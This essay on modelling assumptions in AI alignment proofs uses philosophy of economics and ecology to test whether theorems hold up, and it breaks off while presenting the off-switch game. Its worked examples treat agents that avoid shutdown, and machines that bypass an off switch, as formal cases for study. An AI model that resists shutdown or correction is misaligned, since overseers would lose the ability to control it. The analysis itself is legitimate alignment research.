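# Tractability assumptions and substantive assumptions in AI alignment proofs

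## Assumptions made for convenience and assumptions that carry the conclusion

An alignment theorem is a proved statement about when an AI system would or would not behave as people want. Researchers derive such theorems in formal models, which are small mathematical worlds where they can work out exactly what a machine with a given goal would do. The conclusion is certain within the model, but whether it holds for real machines depends on the model's assumptions, and every model has some false ones. Some assumptions describe the mechanism that the theorem is about, while others are there because the proof would be impossible or much harder without them. Economics and population biology also have to draw conclusions about the world from models with false assumptions, and most of the philosophical work on this problem concerns models in those fields.

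One alignment theorem, which Alexander Turner and four co-authors published in 2021, runs roughly as follows. Place an AI system in a finite world that it sees completely, where shutdown is one of several conditions in which it could remain for good. For most of the goals that the system might have, the best plan for a sufficiently patient system avoids shutdown. The theorem assumes that:

- the world has finitely many states, and what happens next depends only on the present state and on what the system does;
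- the system always knows which state it is in;
- a goal assigns a number to each state, and the system wants the largest total;
- the system finds and follows the best plan for its goal;
- it runs for ever, and distant rewards weigh almost as much with it as near ones;
- staying on leaves it more ways to end up than shutting down does.

No real system satisfies all of these assumptions. A household robot does not see everything, a language model does not plan perfectly, and neither runs forever. How much that matters depends on which assumptions the conclusion needs, and the list alone does not show which those are.

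### The terms, in a building with five states

In a simple example, a robot in an office building has five possible states: in the corridor, kitchen, lift or upstairs office, or switched off. It starts in the corridor, where it can roll into the kitchen, enter the lift or switch itself off. The lift takes it to the office one step later. Once it is in the kitchen, in the office or off, it stays in that state. Each step in the kitchen earns 1 point, each step in the office earns 2, and the other states earn nothing.

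This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states, and the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Where the lift goes doesn't depend on how the robot got into it. This greatly simplifies proofs, because the theorist can give each state a single value, the total reward the robot can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. Each value can be computed from those of the neighbouring states, so five states give five equations. If the past mattered, the theorist would need a value for every possible history, and the number of histories grows with time.

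The points are the robot's reward, a number that the model assigns to each step and the robot tries to accumulate. Because this one number covers the robot's whole goal, any two futures can be compared and "best" has an exact meaning. Rewards also let theorists prove things about goals in general. A goal for this building is a list of five numbers, one for each state, so a theorist can ask what happens under most such lists.

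A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. In a finite MDP with discounting (explained next), at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state and involves no randomness, so a proof about optimal behaviour need only consider the finite set of such policies. There are three in this example, because the agent has a choice only in the corridor.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. From the corridor, the kitchen is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The office gives twice the reward but starts a step later, so it is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ), which is more than the kitchen only when γ is above one half. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen is worth 9 and the office 16.2; with γ = 0.4, they are worth about 0.67 and 0.53, so the robot chooses the kitchen. Discounting helps a proof by keeping an endless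 sum finite. If no step's reward exceeds R, the total cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). The geometric form also helps because each further step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor, so the robot's ranking of two future plans never changes merely because time has passed, and it can use one policy forever.

The horizon is the number of steps over which the model scores the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot does not discount. Over one step the kitchen earns 1 point and the lift 0, over two steps both earn 2, and over three the lift earns 4 and the kitchen 3. A finite horizon keeps the total finite without discounting, and it lets the theorist start at the last step, where the best action is obvious, and work backwards. However, the best action can then depend on how many steps remain, as it does here. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the best policy need not depend on the time step.

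So far the robot has had full observability, meaning it sees the whole state. Under partial observability it would get only signals about the state. Suppose the lift may be broken, which would trap the robot inside forever, and the robot cannot tell from the corridor. If it thinks the lift works with probability p, the lift is worth 2pγ²/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.9 it should take the lift only if p is above about 0.56. Its best action now depends on a belief, which can be any number between 0 and 1 and may reflect everything it has seen before. Assuming full observability means the theorist doesn't have to model this belief. The assumption simplifies models with both a person and a machine even more, because neither has to reason about what the other knows. One such model is the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a human switch it off.

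The building also gives a small example of Turner's theorem. A very patient robot cares only about where it ends up, since one step lost in the lift matters very little compared with an endless stay. It can end up in the kitchen, in the office or off. If these three endings have different rewards, there are six possible orders. "Off" ranks highest in two of them, so the robot stays on in the other four. If the lift is permanently closed, only two endings remain, "off" is the better one in half the orders, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. The conclusion therefore needs the assumption that staying on leaves more endings open.

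### Substantive, Galilean and tractability assumptions

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010), a paper in the philosophy of economics, divides a model's assumptions into three kinds by their role. Substantive assumptions (the paper's term is "substantial") identify the causal factors that make up the mechanism under study. The modeller hopes that these assumptions are realistic, meaning that the mechanism is at work in the world and is strong enough to matter.

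Galilean assumptions, a term from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, set aside a real influence so that the modeller can study the mechanism alone. They are false, and the modeller knows what they leave out. One example is the assumption in Turner's theorem that the system is alone in its world, so nobody notices what it is doing and intervenes.

Modellers make tractability assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, and hope that the falsehood of these assumptions doesn't affect the result. It is often unclear what a more realistic assumption would look like, so modellers tend to replace one tractability assumption with another that is false in a different way.

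Kuorikoski and colleagues use Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region as their example. The model has two identical regions, with farm workers who cannot move between them and factory workers who can. Factories produce more cheaply as they grow, and shipping their goods costs something. Krugman derived that industry concentrates in one region when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. These three factors are substantive. The assumption that farm goods ship for free is Galilean, and later economists found that if farm goods are expensive to ship, industry can stay spread out under conditions where it would gather in Krugman's model. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this against the original model, because the later work had found a further force that Krugman had deliberately excluded. They find it more worrying when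 a result depends on a tractability assumption, because this suggests that the result is an artefact of the mathematics.

This division also appears in an older debate about economic theory. Milton Friedman defended economics against the criticism that its assumptions are unrealistic by claiming that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. Economists who assume away a factor may mean that its effect is negligible, that the theory applies only where the factor is absent, or just that leaving it out for now simplifies the argument. Musgrave called these negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions, and conjectured that under criticism an assumption can change from the first kind into the others without anyone noticing. An economist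 may at first claim that a factor hardly matters and later claim only that ignoring it is a useful simplification, without changing the wording in the model.

*Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth* (Mäki 2000) refined the scheme and renamed the heuristic kind "early-step" assumptions, which suggests that a later step will remove them. Frank Hindriks introduced the category of tractability assumptions. *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (Hindriks 2006) distinguishes two levels. "Factor F has no effect" is a first-order assumption and belongs to the model. "We assume this because the problem is intractable otherwise" is a second-order assumption that gives the reason for the first. The first-order assumption may be false without much harm, but the reason for it ought to be true.

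### Icebergs

The scheme often cannot put a whole assumption in one category, because a substantive assumption has to enter the model in a definite mathematical form, and the modeller picks that form for convenience. The result is a mixed assumption, with a substantive part and a convenient part.

Krugman's transport costs are the standard example. Shipping does cost money, and his mechanism depends on that, but modeling a transport industry would also require ships, crews and freight rates. Krugman instead used the "iceberg" cost, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1954. Under it, part of every cargo melts on the way. *Ice(berg) Transport Costs* (Bosker and Buringh, 2020) gives the formula. To deliver x units, a firm must ship τx units, where τ is greater than 1, so transport costs (τ − 1)p per unit delivered, where p is the price at the factory. With τ = 1.25, the firm ships 125 units to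 deliver 100, a fifth of the cargo melts, and transport adds a quarter to the price. This device removes the transport industry from the model and makes the cost of transport always proportional to the price of the goods.

That proportionality is the false part, even for ice. Bosker and Buringh examined the records of the Tudor Ice Company, which shipped natural ice from Boston to the tropics in the nineteenth century. In 1847 a ton of ice cost the company $1.93 in Boston, and loading, freight, landing and sundries added $4.82. The company estimated that 65% of the ice would survive the voyage to New Orleans, which brought the cost of a ton landed there to $10.37. By Bosker and Buringh's breakdown, the melting of the ice itself explains only about $1 of the $8.44 increase. The rest came from per-ton charges that had little to do with the price of ice in Boston.

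Krugman's conclusion does not seem to depend on the false assumption that goods melt in transit. In 2002, Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced the melting with a linear transport charge and still found that industry gathers in one region. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this as a sign that the result depends on transport being costly, not on the melting. But Ottaviano's group also changed the formula for consumers' preferences, which makes the evidence a little less clear. The philosopher Chiara Lisciandra, whose argument Cherrier reports in *The Price of Virtue*, doubts that anyone could change the iceberg form alone, because it fits so closely with the model's other formulas. The form does matter for other conclusions. Bosker and Buringh list studies in which a more realistic treatment of transport changes the quality of the goods that countries export, and even the predicted welfare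 gains from cheaper trade.

Whether an assumption is harmless depends on the conclusion it is used to support. Robert Solow noted in a footnote to *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that transport costs were a negligible complication for David Ricardo's theory of trade but a vital feature of reality for Johann von Thünen. The same is true of γ in the example of the robot in the building. Whether the robot chooses the kitchen or the office depends on γ. But given those points, the robot does not switch itself off at any γ above zero, because the kitchen always beats "off".

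### Why an assumption is there and what it does

Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusion depends on it sensitively, and held that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. He was criticising the growth theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In their model, capital grows at the rate s/a, where s is the share of income saved and a is the capital needed per unit of output, while the labour force grows at an independent rate n. Growth is on a knife-edge because idle workers or idle machines pile up unless the two rates are equal. This instability had been taken for a deep fact about capitalism.

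Solow traced the knife-edge in Harrod and Domar's model to the assumption that production uses capital and labour in fixed proportions. He kept the rest of the model but let firms substitute capital and labour for each other. With the standard formula for production (the Cobb–Douglas function), capital per worker then moves from any positive starting point towards a level at which capital and labour grow at the same rate, so the knife-edge disappears. Harrod and Domar's conclusion therefore depended on fixed proportions, which they had carried over from short-run analysis and which had looked like a routine assumption.

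Solow's own work is a still better example. In 1957 he proposed measuring productivity growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output. Calculating the cost shares requires marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which statistical agencies do not record. Under perfect competition, marginal cost equals price, which they do record. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, concludes that Solow assumed perfect competition for this reason and would rather have done without it. It was therefore a tractability assumption, but it affected the results. Productivity measured in this way rose in booms and fell in recessions, and economists thought productivity itself followed this pattern. Robert Hall dropped the assumption in the 1980s and argued that the pattern arose at least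 partly because firms charge more than marginal cost. In 1995 Werner Roeger found that correcting for this markup accounts for more than 90% of the gap between two measures of productivity growth that should in theory agree.

Hall's correction itself relied on the assumption that productivity growth is constant apart from random deviations. On Hindriks's reading, this was a negligibility assumption for Hall, who thought departures from it were too small to matter. Economists who believe that productivity shocks drive the business cycle, if they were willing to use the same equation at all, would have to justify it as a tractability assumption.

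Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, makes a similar objection to the category as a whole. Calling something a tractability assumption records why someone introduced it, but does not settle how its falsehood affects the result or what one could do about it. Fuller's examples differ on these points. Newton treated each planet as if it were the only one circling the sun, because the mathematics for several planets pulling on one another did not yet exist, but everyone knew what the truer assumption was. Ecologists describe animal populations with equations in which numbers vary continuously, although animals come in whole units, and the correction is again obvious. In both cases one can substitute the true assumption and see what changes. The formula that describes an economic agent's preferences may have no single true version to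 substitute, so one can only try several false ones and see whether they give the same result. This procedure is called robustness analysis, and philosophers dispute its value. Fuller does not object to the procedure itself, but denies that it suits every assumption labelled a tractability assumption.

The objection seems right, and it shows what is awkward about the three-way division. Kuorikoski and colleagues allow that a supposed tractability assumption may prove, when tested, to be Galilean or even substantive. That is a sensible description of how research goes, but it lets the label shift from describing what the modeller intended to describing what the mathematics revealed. It also suggests that a true tractability assumption is harmless by definition. Hall showed that assuming perfect competition had affected the figures, but it was still an assumption made for convenience.

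Why an assumption was made and whether the conclusion depends on it are separate questions. One can often learn the motive from the paper or by asking its author. Testing dependence means checking mathematically whether the conclusion still follows when the assumption is dropped or replaced. Here "tractability assumption" describes only the motive, which is that someone adopted the assumption to make a derivation possible and hoped that its falsehood would do no damage. That hope may be mistaken, because the conclusion can depend on an assumption made for convenience.

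Authors do not always notice which of their assumptions carry the conclusion. Cherrier describes "tractability traps", in which a simplification that economists meant to be temporary becomes the convention of a field and stays for decades. By then few people remember that it was adopted for tractability. MDPs and geometric discounting are conventions of this kind in the study of artificial agents, and alignment papers seldom defend them. Geometric discounting is also a mixed assumption. It combines a substantive claim, that the agent cares less about later rewards, with a convenient one, that its concern shrinks by the same factor at every step. The substantive claim may be true of some machines and false of others, and a theorem could depend on either part.

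## Four ways to test whether a conclusion depends on an assumption

To find out whether a conclusion depends on an assumption, one changes the assumption and tries the derivation again. Let C stand for the core of a model (its substantive assumptions), V1 for an assumption that the theorist made for convenience, and R for the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues write the procedure as a list of derivations, in which ⊢ means that one can derive the right side from the left:

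(C & V1) ⊢ R

(C & V2) ⊢ R

…

(C & Vn) ⊢ R

The philosopher James Woodward calls a result's survival under such exchanges derivational robustness. The theorist usually adds V1 because nobody can derive R from C alone. Together, the first two lines prove that R holds whenever C and at least one of V1 and V2 hold. If the list of alternatives covered every possibility, R would follow from C alone, but modellers can seldom write down such a list, let alone work through it.

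A theorist can change V1 in four ways:

- remove it, and look for either a proof that does without it or a counterexample, which is a case where C holds and R fails;
- replace it with a rival that is just as false;
- correct it by putting something truer in its place, which philosophers call de-idealization;
- vary a parameter in it, as far as the parameter's limit.

If a theorist proves conclusion C without assumption V1, then C does not depend on V1. A counterexample shows that C does not follow from the remaining assumptions alone, but adding an assumption weaker than V1 may be enough. If the theorist finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the question stays open.

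Replacing and correcting an assumption both substitute V2 for V1, but they support different inferences. In a correction, V2 is truer than V1, so V2's result is the one to believe, and comparing the results shows how much error V1 introduced. If both assumptions are false, as in a replacement, neither result is a reason to reject the other, and only their agreement could support the conclusion. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether such agreement does support it.

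In the handbook chapter *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) classify robustness tests by how deeply they change the model. Modellers can vary a parameter, change the model's structure by removing, adding or replacing assumptions, or rebuild the model in another mathematical framework, for instance by simulating individual animals instead of using equations for whole populations. The first three tests above are structural, unless the new assumption requires a different framework.

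### Staying on or shutting down

Suppose an agent chooses once between two plans. It can take a reward of 1 now, after which its operators shut it down for good, or take 0 now and then receive 1 at every later step. The present reward has weight 1, so the agent stays on if the weights of the later rewards add up to more than 1. That total depends on the discounting formula and on whether there is a last step. In the table, T is the number of steps including the present one, and t is the number of steps from now.

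| Weight of a reward t steps away | Last step? | Total weight of later steps | The agent stays on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵗ (geometric) | no | γ/(1 − γ) | γ is above 1/2 |
| 1 (no discounting) | after T steps | T − 1 | T is above 2 |
| 1/(1 + kt) (hyperbolic) | no | infinite | always |

In the last row, k is a positive number that sets how steeply the weights fall. The total is infinite because 1/(1 + kt) is at least 1/(1 + k) times 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. With k = 1, three later steps are enough, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is a little more than 1.

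Agents of all three kinds can prefer to stay on, so that conclusion does not depend on the geometric formula. The threshold of one half does depend on it, because the condition in the second row concerns the number of steps instead, and the third row has no threshold. The substantive part of the assumption is that the agent cares about the future. An agent that gives no weight to later steps takes the 1 and lets its operators shut it down, whichever formula is used.

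This example is simple enough for the first test to succeed. The formulas can be replaced with any non-negative weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … on the later steps. The agent stays on exactly when w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + … is greater than 1, and every row of the table is a special case. Kuorikoski and colleagues describe the same kind of success in general terms. A modeller who has assumed that Y is a fixed multiple of X may later prove the result for any Y that rises with X, which shows that the original assumption was stronger than necessary. The general version also shows that some concern for the future is not enough to make the agent stay on. With γ = 0.4 the agent cares to some extent about every future step, but it chooses shutdown because the later steps weigh only about 0.67 in total, less than the present step's weight of 1.

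Some assumptions cannot simply be removed, because they make a quantity well defined. With no last step and γ equal to 1, staying on is worth 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A plan that paid half as much at each step would also have infinite value, so the model could no longer rank two plans that both go on forever. A theorist who gives up γ below 1 therefore needs another way to compare plans. The second row adds a last step. The theorist could instead use the long-run average reward per step, which is 1 for staying on and 0 for shutdown, so the agent always stays on. Hyperbolic weights can also give infinite totals, so "always" in the third row relies on a convention that one plan beats another if its running total moves ahead and stays ahead. A discount factor below 1 both keeps the total finite and sets how much the future matters. A theorem may depend on only one of these effects,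 and the way to find out is to replace the discount factor with another method of making plans comparable.

To correct an assumption, the theorist has to know in which direction it is wrong. The example assumes that nobody interferes with an agent that stays on. Suppose instead that at each later step there is a probability q that the operators switch it off anyway, before it collects that step's reward. A reward t steps away now counts for (γ(1 − q))ᵗ on average, so the agent stays on if γ(1 − q) is above one half. For small q, the result keeps the same form but the threshold for γ rises, to about 0.56 when q = 0.1. If q is one half or more, the result no longer holds, because no value of γ below 1 is enough and the agent takes the certain reward.

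The fourth test can connect models that looked separate. If the geometric agent's horizon is also limited to T steps, the later steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹. With three steps, the agent stays on if γ is above about 0.62. With four, the threshold is about 0.54, and it falls towards one half as T grows, so an infinite horizon approximates a long one reasonably well. If γ goes to 1 while T stays fixed, the condition for staying on becomes the one in the second row.

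Taking a limit can also mislead. In the third row, the agent stays on however large k is. But as k grows, the weight of each later step shrinks towards zero, so an agent at the limit would care only about the present and choose shutdown. With k = 10, it takes more than 14,000 later steps to outweigh the present one. If the model stops after 100 steps, the later ones weigh only about 0.5 in total, and the agent chooses shutdown. The conclusion that the agent always stays on therefore depends on the endless horizon as much as on the hyperbolic formula, and a theorist who changed only the formula would have missed this.

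### A result that has survived many changes

Philosophers who write about robustness keep returning to a result from ecology. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the model in its usual form. V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m, while a and b describe how often predators catch prey and how well they turn it into offspring. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Over a cycle, prey average m/(ba) and predators average r/a, the values at which neither population changes. If something such as a pesticide or a fishing fleet kills both species at the same rate d, then r falls to r − d and m rises to m + d, so the average number of prey goes up and the average number of predators goes down. This is the Volterra principle, which Vito Volterra derived to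 explain why predators had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

Nothing in nature follows these equations exactly. In them, prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, and predators can eat any amount. Ecologists and philosophers have since limited the growth of prey, allowed prey to take cover, and tried other formulas for how many prey a predator catches. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman replaced the equations with a simulation of individual animals. The principle held under all of these changes. There is also a proof of the strongest kind. As Harris reports, Tim Räz showed in 2017 that the principle holds in a more general model, provided that average numbers coincide with the relevant equilibrium. In 2010, Kuorikoski and colleagues had thought that such proofs would be the exception.

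The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. Houkes and colleagues recall a 2012 argument by two of them that Weisberg and Reisman used the principle to choose their simulation, replacing a version that did not show the effect with a more sophisticated one that did. A modeller who adjusts a second model until it reproduces the first one's result has calibrated it, so the agreement between them is guaranteed. This is still a sensible way to build a simulation, since it should reproduce what is already known.

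Replacing an assumption can be more useful when the conclusion fails than when it holds again. Houkes and colleagues give an example from models of scientific communities, in which simulated researchers choose between rival theories and share their findings. In a model by Kevin Zollman, communities sometimes do better when their members share less. Other modellers obtained similar results in a different framework. AnneMarie Borg and co-authors then built a model in which researchers exchange arguments, and could not reproduce the finding. They traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, which helped them specify what kind of research the earlier result applied to.

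A failure may expose either an artefact of the mathematics or a real influence that the theorist had not considered. Kuorikoski and colleagues suggest deciding between these by asking how much confidence the assumption deserved beforehand and whether the dependence makes sense in terms of the real system. In the shutdown example, T has to be above 2, which makes sense because an agent with only one later step has nothing extra to gain by waiting. If a result held only when T was even, one would suspect an artefact of the mathematics.

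### What false models can show when they agree

The biologist Richard Levins started the philosophical discussion in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that biologists could study a problem using several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified the problem in different ways. If all the models gave the same result, that result probably did not depend on the details of any one simplification.

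Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models might reflect only what the models have in common, not anything about the world. If one of the models is known to be true, a result they all share must also be true, but modellers rarely know this. If all the models are known to be false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. Orzack and Sober gave the example that all models in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population have an infinite population, although no real population is infinite.

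Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that some parts of a model can be true while others are false. Every model contains some falsehood, so only the second situation ever arises, but within it some assumptions deserve more belief than others. Suppose a theorist has good reason to believe C and none to believe V1. If a result is derived from both, it may depend entirely on V1. If the same result also follows from C and V2, the theorist has more reason to think it depends on C. The infinite population is an assumption the modeller makes to remove chance fluctuations. Nobody proposes that selection causes it, so it was never a result that robustness analysis was supposed to support.

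That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on the prior confidence in C. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) accept this. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* says that the procedure makes sense only if the substantive assumptions are at least reasonably realistic. The paper was a reply to Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who had offered a counterexample from auction theory. It concerns a theorem that, under certain conditions, different kinds of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average. The theorem survives many changes of assumption, but it fails when the bidders' valuations are not independent of one another, as when they all rely on the same rumours about an oil field. Kuorikoski and colleagues respond that independence is a core assumption of the theorem and is known to be false, so the analysis has succeeded by showing what the result depends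 on. But that was clear only after someone had tested independence. Before then, the many assumptions replaced without harm would have looked reassuring, even though independence was not among them.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also argued that a family of models cannot identify a cause until true assumptions have replaced all of its false ones. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that only reality would pass this test. By this standard, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They hold that confidence comes in degrees and grows as a community of modellers works through the assumptions. The second counterexample is a model of how forests change over time. Its author had replaced the assumption that a new tree immediately takes the place of a dead one, but had kept other false assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that replacing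 one assumption is far too little to make the result credible.

A correct proof settles whether R follows from C and V2. The dispute is about whether R is true of some actual machine. Harris asks whether "R depends on C" is a claim about "model land" or about the actual world, and criticizes defenders of robustness for treating the first kind of claim as if it were the second. In the shutdown example, the algebra proves that the threshold of one half comes from the geometric formula, but not that any real system adds up weighted rewards.

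### Independent lies

Levins wanted the lies to be independent, but it is hard to say what this means. Harris begins with a case where independence gives us reason to accept a result. Someone steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, and each shows 300 pounds. It would be a strange coincidence for all of them to be broken in the same way, so the person should accept the reading. The argument works because the person's weight causes each reading. The truth of a theorem's conclusion has no comparable link to its derivation from a set of axioms. Even when a false model yields a true conclusion, the conclusion's truth doesn't explain why the model yielded it.

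Kuorikoski and colleagues had tried to state the requirement in terms of probability. They proposed that, if R is true, a modeller's expectation that R follows from C and V1 should be independent of the expectation that it follows from C and V2. Harris shows that this fails because a modeller who learns that the first derivation works ought to become more confident about the second. Both derivations contain C, and C may be what makes the first one work. With the scales, by contrast, someone who already knows their weight, and knows that scales measure weight, learns nothing about the second scale from the first.

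Harris then tries to repair the argument by assuming that R really does depend on C in the world, instead of assuming R. A modeller who already knows this learns less from the first derivation, so independence becomes more plausible. Independence still fails in most cases, because the two models usually share other convenient assumptions, and success with one model makes success with the other more likely. Also, if at most one of two formulas can describe the world adequately, success with the first is a reason to think that it is the adequate one, and so to expect less of the second.

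*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply, accepts the criticism but argues that the failure of independence that Harris identified is a sign that the procedure is working. If the first derivation makes the second more likely because both contain C, then modellers are treating C as a likely source of the result, and they should do so even more after the second derivation succeeds. A modeller who thought that R might depend on V1 learns from a derivation without V1 that it does not, so the probability of that dependence falls to zero. This gain requires only that the probability was positive beforehand, not that the two derivations are independent.

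The paper separates this gain from high confidence in the result, which requires each assumption shared by all the models to be true or to turn out to be unnecessary in the same way. The paper calls this condition absolute independence and admits that models usually fail it. But exchanges before the last one can clearly still teach us something. On this account, Harris and the defenders of robustness were mostly answering different questions. Harris asked when a result is fit for explaining and predicting real events. Kuorikoski and colleagues were justified in claiming an increase in confidence, but they supported that claim with an argument from coincidence that, if sound, would have supported a far stronger one.

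Exchanging one formula for another can still miss an assumption that both share. Suppose the first formula amounts to A1 together with G, and the second to A2 together with G. If the conclusion survives the exchange, it doesn't depend on A1 or A2 in particular, but it may still depend on G. In Krugman's model of industry, G could be the assumption that transport costs rise with distance, which the iceberg and linear formulas share. That assumption is harmless because it is true. The geometric and hyperbolic agents both add up their rewards over time, have no last step, and are certain to receive their rewards. Cutting off the hyperbolic agent after 100 steps showed that having no last step can matter. Adding up rewards matters too. An agent that ignored delay and judged a plan by its single best reward would be indifferent between the two plans, since each contains a 1 and nothing better.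 Trying more discounting formulas would not have revealed this, because each would still have added up the rewards.

The reply to Harris therefore supports a modest use of robustness. A theorist can rule out assumptions one at a time as the source of a conclusion, and each one ruled out is a real gain. How much confidence the theorem then deserves depends on which assumptions remain, and the theorist may not have identified all of them.

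### How much a second derivation adds

Aki Lehtinen, who wrote with Kuorikoski and Marchionni, has since tried to turn this process of elimination into rules. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* gives one rule for raising confidence that a result R needs an assumption X, and another for lowering it. If modellers derive R from a new combination of assumptions that includes X, they should become more confident that R needs X. If they derive R from a combination without X, they should become less confident, and if earlier derivations in the same family of models used X, they should abandon the idea that R needs it.

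Volterra's first derivation used the core together with the assumptions that prey cannot hide, that crowding does not slow the growth of predators, and that the poison affects both species in proportion. This derivation raised the standing of all four under the first rule. When modellers later let prey hide and obtained the same result, the second rule removed that assumption from consideration, while the first rule raised the standing of the other three again. The rules do not establish that the remaining three are needed, and later work showed that the principle also holds under some changes to the assumption about crowding.

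The second rule also deals with an old puzzle about irrelevant premises. Anyone can add "the moon is made of green cheese" to the premises of a valid proof, and the proof remains valid. Under the first rule alone, the new proof would count as evidence that the result depends on the added premise. Under the second rule, the result does not need that premise, because the original proof did not use it.

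Lehtinen requires that the exchange eliminate an assumption that someone seriously thought might be responsible for the result. If everyone already regarded the assumption as irrelevant, proving so adds next to nothing. The gain is large when the suspicion was strong and confidence in the core was still low. Repeating the same derivation adds nothing, whereas repeating an experiment can reveal a mistake in the first attempt. By this standard, showing that the shutdown result holds for hyperbolic as well as geometric weights is useful, because the thresholds differ and a reader might have expected the result to vanish. Showing that it holds when every reward is 5 points instead of 1 adds nothing, since multiplying all rewards by 5 cannot change which plan is better.

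In 2025 Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected to the rules on the grounds that a derivation is a logical truth. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so learning one cannot change any other probability. Lehtinen accepts that the rules make sense only for people who do not already know every consequence of their assumptions. This is true of every working mathematician, and proving theorems would otherwise seem to have little point. But this limit means that the gain in confidence reflects consequences that modellers had failed to see, and they may have had poor reasons for suspecting one assumption and trusting another.

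Lehtinen also accepts Orzack and Sober's central point that deriving a result again adds no new observations. The gain is "non-empirical" until evidence comes from elsewhere, and Lehtinen describes how it can. In climate science, a family of models implies both a temperature record that scientists can check and a future temperature that they cannot. Evidence for the first supports the second only if both come from the same parts of the model. If the checked result came from the physics of carbon dioxide and the forecast came from an arbitrary formula for clouds, a good match with the record would give little support to the forecast. If both results survive changes to the cloud formula, they are more likely to share a source, so the record supports the forecast more strongly. Conversely, if a result turns out not to need some assumption, evidence that the assumption is true is no longer a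 reason to believe the result.

### Changing one assumption at a time

All of this assumes that a theorist can replace one assumption while keeping the others fixed. O'Loughlin (2022), in *Model robustness in economics*, discusses Chiara Lisciandra's doubt that this is possible for convenient assumptions in general, including the iceberg formula. Her concern is that replacing an assumption may change the model's main structure, in which case comparing the results no longer compares the same model under two assumptions. In Krugman's case, the iceberg formula preserves the simple demand curves that the rest of the derivation relies on.

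The shutdown example has this problem on a small scale. The second row of the table removes the discounting in the first, but it also adds a last step, because an undiscounted agent with no last step has infinite totals. If the results had disagreed, nobody could have said which of the two changes was responsible.

There are two possible replies, which help in different cases. The first is to specify more clearly what has to stay fixed. In their 2012 paper, Kuorikoski and colleagues describe the iceberg and linear formulas as two ways of expressing one claim, that transport costs more over longer distances. Only that claim must stay the same. Each formula must bring in a different falsehood, the "icebergness" or the "linearity", and there should be no prior reason to think that the two falsehoods push the result in the same direction. On this view, other equations can be adjusted as long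 as the claim stays intact. Deciding whether it does takes judgement, and becomes harder as more equations change.

The other reply is to connect the two models through an intermediate one, changing one assumption at a time. The geometric agent with a last step can serve as the intermediate model because it has both γ and T. If we add a last step to the endless geometric model with γ = 0.9, the agent still stays on whenever T is above 2. If we then raise γ to 1 with T fixed, nothing changes. With γ = 0.6, adding the last step already makes a difference, because the agent then needs four steps instead of three. A suitable intermediate model isn't always available. None connects Volterra's equations to a simulation of individual animals one assumption at a time, and agreement between such distant models supports the result but is little evidence about any particular assumption in either.

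### Naming the alternatives

Authors sometimes defend a simplification by saying that a more realistic model would surely give the same result. This claim is empty if it means only that some realistic model would. If the result is false of the real system, no set of true assumptions implies it, because true premises cannot have a false consequence. If the result is true and has an explanation, the true assumptions in that explanation imply it, whether or not anyone has found them. So some realistic model gives the same result exactly when the result is true. Checking the claim therefore requires checking the result itself, and the unrealistic model does not help with that.

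A claim that a conclusion doesn't depend on an assumption is more informative when it names the alternatives. "The agent also stays on if its discounting is hyperbolic with k = 10" can be proved or refuted, and the answer turned out to depend on the number of steps. A stronger claim covers a whole class of alternatives, for instance that the agent stays on under any improvement in the description of how its operators behave. An operator who switches the agent off with probability one half at each step is a counterexample to this. A narrower but more precise claim does hold. With geometric discounting, no last step and a constant probability q of interference, the agent stays on exactly when γ(1 − q) is above one half.

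## Full observability: the off-switch game

The off-switch game models a machine that can prevent a person from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that the machine has good reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to serve the person and is unsure what that person wants. The proof assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Later authors dropped this assumption and found that even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person will sometimes bypass the switch.

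### Why waiting is best when the human knows enough

The machine is considering a single action, such as booking a flight for the human. The action's value to her is U, which may be positive or negative. The machine does not know U, but it has a probability for each value that U could take. It moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once without asking, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
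- propose the action and wait for the human, who either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches it off (worth 0).

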